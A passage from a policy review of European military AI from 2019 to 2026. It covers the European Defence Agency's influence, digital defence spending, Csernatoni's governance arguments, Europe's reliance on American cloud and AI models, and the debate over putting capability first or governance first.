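|---|---|---|---|
| Boulanin and colleagues | Favourable: a working forum for ministers and experts | Unproven: ministers agree on human control, but the EU already held that view | No verdict |
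| Finabel | Favourable: experts from every member state attended | Doubtful: little consensus on regulation | No verdict |
| Stijnman | Recommends a coordinating role | No verdict | Recommends a role in connecting weapons |
| Lappas | Favourable: the Hub can link innovators with military planners | No verdict | Critical: few contracts, for lack of a budget |
| Beyond the Horizon | Favourable: a more capable coordinator | Doubtful: states still guard their autonomy | Unproven: no clear gain in mass or speed |

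Nearly all the favourable verdicts are about the Agency's work as a convener. Most of the blanks elsewhere are there because the paper was about something else, so they are not evidence that the Agency failed.

### Studies that do not mention the Agency

Carnegie Europe's articles on military AI of July 2024 and June 2026 do not mention the Agency. This omission is not necessarily a verdict on the Agency's influence, even though Carnegie's main interest is governance and the Agency has been working on trustworthy AI. For example, an article may be short or concerned with what the EU as a whole should do, or its author may regard the Agency as an instrument of the member states and discuss those instead.

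Ignorance is often the least likely reason for a paper to omit the Agency. Franke, for example, almost certainly knew of the Agency when she left it out. Secrecy better explains the omissions in the early years, since outsiders could not credit the Agency with documents it had not released. Some influence also leaves no public trace, because an official who changes a draft after a meeting in Brussels seldom records why.

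The first of the two Carnegie articles appeared ten months before the white paper, so it could not have discussed the published text. The second appeared 13 months after the white paper and does not mention it, which suggests that a specialist could by then write about European military AI without needing the Agency's main publication on the subject. This is modest evidence about the Agency's visibility among researchers. It would be stronger if several studies of EU rules for military AI had listed the other institutions involved and omitted the Agency.

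The white paper's visibility among researchers does not measure its influence on defence ministries. A ministry engineer could use its testing methods every week without any think tank noticing. To find out, a researcher would have to ask the engineer or compare the ministry's testing rules from before and after May 2025.

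## Verdicts on Europe's progress, 2020 to 2026

Analysts who assess Europe as a whole have changed their main complaint since 2019. Franke had found that governments hardly discussed military AI in public. By 2026, analysts were saying that governments spent quickly on new defence technology without agreeing on its purpose, and ran much of it on American software. Simona Soare and Raluca Csernatoni each wrote about the subject several times in these years, so their work shows which parts of the diagnosis changed.

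### Soare on the transatlantic gap

In 2020 Soare wrote a brief for the EUISS, the EU's security institute, on what the Pentagon's 2019 AI strategy meant for Europe. Forces that fight together need to exchange data and make decisions at a similar pace. She argued that if American forces adopted AI much faster, their allies would have to imitate them, buy American systems or fall behind. The unclassified summary of the Pentagon's strategy praised foreign allies but did not mention NATO or European allies.

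Soare saw a second divide inside Europe, where seven of the 27 EU states accounted for 90% of defence research and development on AI. The few PESCO projects on AI had no delivery deadline. She thought European forces might need ten years to acquire the kind of systems the Pentagon was planning, while American AI programmes were taking less than two. But she also explained that this comparison exaggerates the American lead, because the short programmes mostly produced prototypes for a single unit and, according to a RAND study she quoted, some investments might yield products only after 5 to 15 years.

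In 2020 she wrote that Europeans had less old software to replace than the Americans and could use AI to "leapfrog forward". That hope has held up badly. In 2023 she reported that some European states had gone a decade or longer without security-critical updates to key information systems.

Soare wrote *European Defence and AI* in March 2021 for RSIS, a research school in Singapore, while she was a senior associate analyst at the EUISS. She objected that Europeans said they wanted to lead the world in AI but used it mainly to improve existing programmes step by step. By November 2021 she was publishing with the IISS in London. In her chapter "European Military AI: Why Regional Approaches Are Lagging Behind", included in Raska and Bitzinger's *The AI Wave in Defence Innovation* (2023), she took the lag as given and asked what caused it, although she also thought that others often underestimated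 or neglected Europe's role.

### Old systems and digital spending

Soare gave her fullest explanation that August in *Digitalisation of Defence in NATO and the EU* (2023), which argued that European forces had to put their data in order before they could seriously consider using AI in battle. Many still recorded the readiness of people and equipment by hand. Software that predicts when a brigade will run out of shells needs accurate stock counts, but when EU governments wanted to buy ammunition together to replace what they had sent to Ukraine, they struggled to report quickly how much they had left.

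Industry and government officials told Soare that a digital project in European defence took at least ten years from first concept to delivery. She also estimated what governments spent on digital capabilities, including cyber security:

| Country | Digital spending, 2022–23 (US$ billion) | Share of defence budget |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.3 | 8.3% |
| France | 2.8–3.2 | 6.0–6.8% |
| Netherlands | 0.6–1.1 | 3.6–6.0% |
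| Germany | 1.1–1.4 | 2.0–2.6% |
| Italy | 0.2–0.5 | 0.9–1.8% |
| Spain | 0.06 | 0.4% |
| United States | 55.2 | 6.8% |

The six European countries together spent $10–12 billion, about a fifth of the American total. Soare called this persistent underinvestment, but most of the gap comes from their smaller defence budgets. If all six had spent 6.8% of those budgets, the American share, they would have reached only about $15 billion. The estimates are rough because governments do not report digital spending separately. The German figure understates the country's spending because it leaves out the special defence fund created outside the normal budget, which reserved money for digital projects.

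Spending also explains less than the table suggests. In March 2025 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, published *European Digital Defence Priorities in an Uncertain World*, which compares Britain, France, Germany, Poland and Spain. Sylvia (2025) interviewed 39 people from industry, government, universities and multinational organisations for it. She avoided a detailed analysis of spending because higher investment does not necessarily help a ministry overcome its other problems.

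Britain devoted the largest share of its budget to digital capabilities, yet some operators in its defence ministry were still using Windows 98. At one cyber operations centre, obsolete systems made it impossible to automate a fifth of the data processes. A senior official had heard at least six different descriptions of the ministry's planned new network. France was more successful at getting systems into wide use, partly because it accepted 70–80% of the ideal performance. But it insisted on French suppliers, which made its systems harder to connect to those of its allies.

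All five countries lacked people with digital skills, which weakens the case that the problem is mainly about budgets. However, Spain, which spent the least in Soare's table, also performed worst in RUSI's study.

### Csernatoni on scattered projects and their purpose

Csernatoni, a fellow at Carnegie Europe, was more interested in what Europe wanted military AI for. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a network of research institutes, published her paper *Weaponizing Innovation* in July 2023, and SIPRI hosts it. The paper traces the EU's support for military AI from its first pilot project on drone swarms to the European Defence Fund (Csernatoni, 2023). She warned that without a common vision, these efforts could become "scattered pieces of an absent overarching intellectual puzzle". She also warned that promoting AI as a solution in defence legitimises a militaristic idea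 of innovation, which may conflict with the EU's promise of trustworthy and human-centric AI.

The first warning implies that the EU should organise its military AI projects better, while the second may be a reason to have fewer of them. Csernatoni could reply that a strategy should resolve this tension by stating which uses the EU wants and which it rejects. The paper has a section on the Agency's AI initiatives, so she knew of the Agency's work when she left it out of her later Carnegie articles.

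A year later, Csernatoni (2024) put more weight on rules. *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield* called on the EU to lead a coalition for global governance of military AI, adopt a strategy for prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons, and base a framework for other military uses on the AI Act's levels of risk. She considered existing initiatives, such as the American political declaration of 2023, non-binding and watered down. She argued that governments should not regulate the technology only at national level, because its effects cross borders and the European Defence Fund shows that member states can act together on defence.

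The second reason is only partly convincing. The Fund attaches conditions to its grants, including its rule on autonomous weapons, but a government does not have to meet them when it pays for a weapon itself. The Fund's members agreed to share research money, which is much easier than agreeing on how their armies may fight.

By June 2026, Csernatoni was also writing about money and dependence. *Europe Needs a Strategy for Its Turn to New Defense Tech* (Csernatoni, 2026) argued that the EU was rapidly funding drones, missile defence and satellites without a clear account of the wars it was preparing for or the political limits it wanted to keep. She wrote that programmes that shield Europe show how it might absorb pressure, but show less about how it would hold the initiative.

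Her complaint about the missing vision had hardly changed in three years, but spending had sped up, which made the lack of a plan more costly. She gives no budget figures and examines no project in detail, so the article is more an argument about purpose than an audit. She acknowledges the objection that the EU may need to carry out its existing strategies instead of writing another. That objection has some force, but it doesn't answer her question about which tasks Europe must be able to perform without foreign suppliers.

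### Rearmament and American software

IISS assessments support the claim that spending has risen faster than independence. In its 2024 assessment, the IISS found that NATO's European members spent 50% more on defence that year than ten years earlier, as Euronews (2024) reported, but that unstable public financing still discouraged industry from investing.

The 2025 assessment focused more on software. According to the IISS summary, it covered gaps in hardware, such as long-range strike and air defence, and in the software that modern operations need. European forces relied heavily on American providers of hyperscale cloud computing (computing power rented from very large data centres), and the institute thought this was unlikely to change soon. According to the institute's figures, reported in The National's *Europe warned of gaping defence holes when US departs* (2025), 53% of the $245 billion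 contracted since 2022 went to European systems and 36%, or about $88 billion, went to American equipment.

These shares probably overstate Europe's independence in AI, because a vehicle built in Europe counts as European even if its data ends up on an American cloud.

More money did not quickly close the gaps. Heuclin's *Europe faces large 'shortfalls' in its defence* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the IISS described European military spending as growing at record levels but Europe as still "ill-prepared". The EU's own institute, EUISS, reached a similar verdict in *Rebuilding deterrence* (2026). It concluded that Europe spends about half as much as the United States but gets far less collective fighting power for it, because its forces and purchases are fragmented. Europe also still relies heavily on the Americans for command and intelligence, two areas where armed forces have many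 uses for AI.

A think-tank analysis published in April found that most European countries used American cloud providers for national defence. *Europe's defence cloud reliance risks US 'kill switch,' think tank warns* (Desmarais, 2026) reported its warning that the service could stop at any time. That danger was hypothetical, but in June 2026 Europeans did lose access to some American technology when Washington restricted foreign access to advanced AI models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. By the time of NATO's Ankara summit in July, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the American government as deciding which allies could use the models most capable of cyber operations.

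In *The Neo-Prime Time*, an October brief for ICDS, Tevian Thomson (2026) responded to the restrictions by proposing that Europe grow its own "neo-primes", young companies like the American firms Palantir and Anduril that build military systems around AI. The Dutch state secretary for defence had called for a working alternative to Palantir, and in November Siebold, Loeve and colleagues (2026) reported in *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* that defence ministries were looking for ways to rely less on the company.

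New companies would solve only part of the problem. Thomson divides AI into three layers, with chips and data centres at the bottom, general models in the middle and applications on top. Neo-primes mostly work in the top layer, whereas the June restrictions applied to the middle one. A European equivalent of Palantir that built its products on an American model could lose access to that model, just as a ministry could. Thomson recognises this and wants control of all three layers, or at least uninterrupted access to them.

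The most direct recent verdict on Europe's progress is *Europeanising NATO: Artificial Intelligence*, a brief by Helena Eglit, Tomas Jermalavičius and Grete Põder that ICDS published on 24 November 2026. They concluded that AI adoption was uneven across NATO's European members and that these states had to be able to use AI, especially advanced models, in defence without the United States. RUSI's comparison supports the first claim, since it found France rolling out its own systems while Poland relied heavily on foreign technology and Spain lagged behind.

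For the second claim, ICDS cites a change in American policy. European governments had assumed that AI-enabled weapons bought from the United States would follow principles the allies shared, so they relied on Washington to uphold those principles as well as to supply the weapons. The second Trump administration then issued a presidential memorandum calling for faster military adoption of the most advanced AI, and a new Pentagon strategy put speed ahead of regulation.

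ICDS's remedy, "an entire European AI ecosystem", is very ambitious. Csernatoni considers complete self-sufficiency neither affordable nor desirable, and wants Europe to be able to keep operating when a supplier becomes unreliable. ECFR's *Code, clouds, satellite* more specifically proposes that Europe control only the layers whose loss could halt or blind an operation, such as mission software and encrypted data links. In *European Cloud Adoption for National Security*, a RUSI paper supported by Amazon Web Services, Jarnecki accepts some dependence as inevitable. Amazon has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the IISS also expected reliance on American clouds to last. Controlling only the critical layers seems more realistic than building an entire ecosystem, provided that governments actually identify those layers.

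### Capability first or governance first

Some of these analysts would focus on getting AI into service, and others on settling its limits first. The case for putting capability first starts from Ukraine, where, as Thomson notes, both sides develop and deploy drones quickly to gain an advantage. On this view, Russia will still have the weapons if Europe spends the next few years on rules. *The EU and military AI governance* (2024), from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), questioned whether the EU could champion global rules when it had left military uses out of the AI Act, had very limited powers in defence and lagged behind the United States and China in AI.

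Csernatoni's fullest answer to the capability argument is *The Fog of AI War*, an April 2026 article partly funded by the EU. She accepts that military AI saves lives and that adversaries will use it whatever democracies decide, but objects that machines can produce targets faster than people can judge them. Israel's Lavender system scored tens of thousands of Palestinian men on how likely they were to be militants, and analysts reportedly spent an average of 20 seconds on each recommendation. Another system, Gospel, produced 200 targets in under two weeks, while human officers might have found 50 in a year. She therefore wants some targeting to remain slow and calls for enforceable European red lines, from research through to doctrine.

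Csernatoni's examples come from Israeli and American operations. They show what can go wrong, but not that European forces would make the same mistakes. Supporters of faster adoption could also argue that nobody can deliberate while a ballistic missile is on its way. Csernatoni accepts this and praises AI that coordinates air defences.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about strikes on people and places, and even there the two sides may disagree less than they appear to. The fastest Ukrainian targeting time that Stijnman cited, three minutes, is nine times as long as those 20-second reviews. A commander could strike a single target quickly and still review it properly. The review fails when software proposes a hundred times as many targets and the number of reviewers stays the same, so limiting the number of targets might protect human judgement better than a general preference for slower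 decisions.

The capability-first side's best argument is ICDS's point about imported principles. A government that depends on a foreign supplier may be unable to enforce its own rules, because the supplier can change the product or the terms. Csernatoni came close to saying this herself in June 2026. But a European supplier does not guarantee restraint. The ministry still has to write the limits into its contract, which is easier before the system exists than after an army has trained with it.

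The weakest part of the governance-first case is the hope that the EU will lead the world to binding rules. FIIA's doubts still apply, and the largest military power has moved away from such rules. SIPRI (2025) proposed confidence-building measures to reduce uncertainty between states as a more modest way past the deadlock. GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and Allied Defence* argues that the greatest risk for Europe is unmanaged divergence between NATO and the EU, which could leave allies unready in a crisis. Common technical standards would help reduce that risk, but ECFR's *NATO’s digital arsenal* warns that whoever defines them will control how allies operate and upgrade their forces.

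### Germany and the joint fighter

Franke's claim that Germany avoided the subject of military AI was fair in 2019 but is now out of date. The defence ministry has published the AI concept she thought unlikely. RUSI called the Bundeswehr's focus on AI promising, and by August 2026 Munich was becoming a centre for young companies that make AI-powered drones and military software. Germany's May 2026 drone programme with Ukraine also suggests progress, but people fly many drones by hand, so a drone order alone does not prove progress in AI.

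The change was gradual. In 2023, IISS's *Software-defined Defence* still described German, French and British efforts to build forces around software as small and at an early stage. By 2025, Germany's problem was more one of execution than of silence on military AI. RUSI found that year that bureaucracy, aversion to risk and a lack of digital skills were holding the Bundeswehr back.

Franke had also expected some national differences to last. Germany's reluctance proved less durable than she expected, most likely because Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed what German politicians could say about defence. France fits her expectation better, since it judges military technology by whether France controls it, as it did in 2019.

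Her warning about joint weapons is harder to judge. She feared that disagreement over AI could damage projects such as the Future Combat Air System, and by 2025 that project was in serious trouble. But the main dispute was between two companies. Dassault, the French lead contractor for the fighter, wanted more authority over the design and the choice of suppliers, while Airbus, which represents Germany, defended its agreed share of the work. The governments also needed different aircraft, since France wanted one that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier.

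Late in 2025, French and German officials were reportedly considering dropping the joint aircraft and keeping the "combat cloud", the network meant to connect crewed jets with drones. This is nearly the opposite of what Franke feared, because the cloud is the part that depends most on AI. But it doesn't prove her wrong, because the fighter was not due in service until about 2040, and the partners disagreed about who would build it long before they had to decide what its software could do without a pilot's consent.
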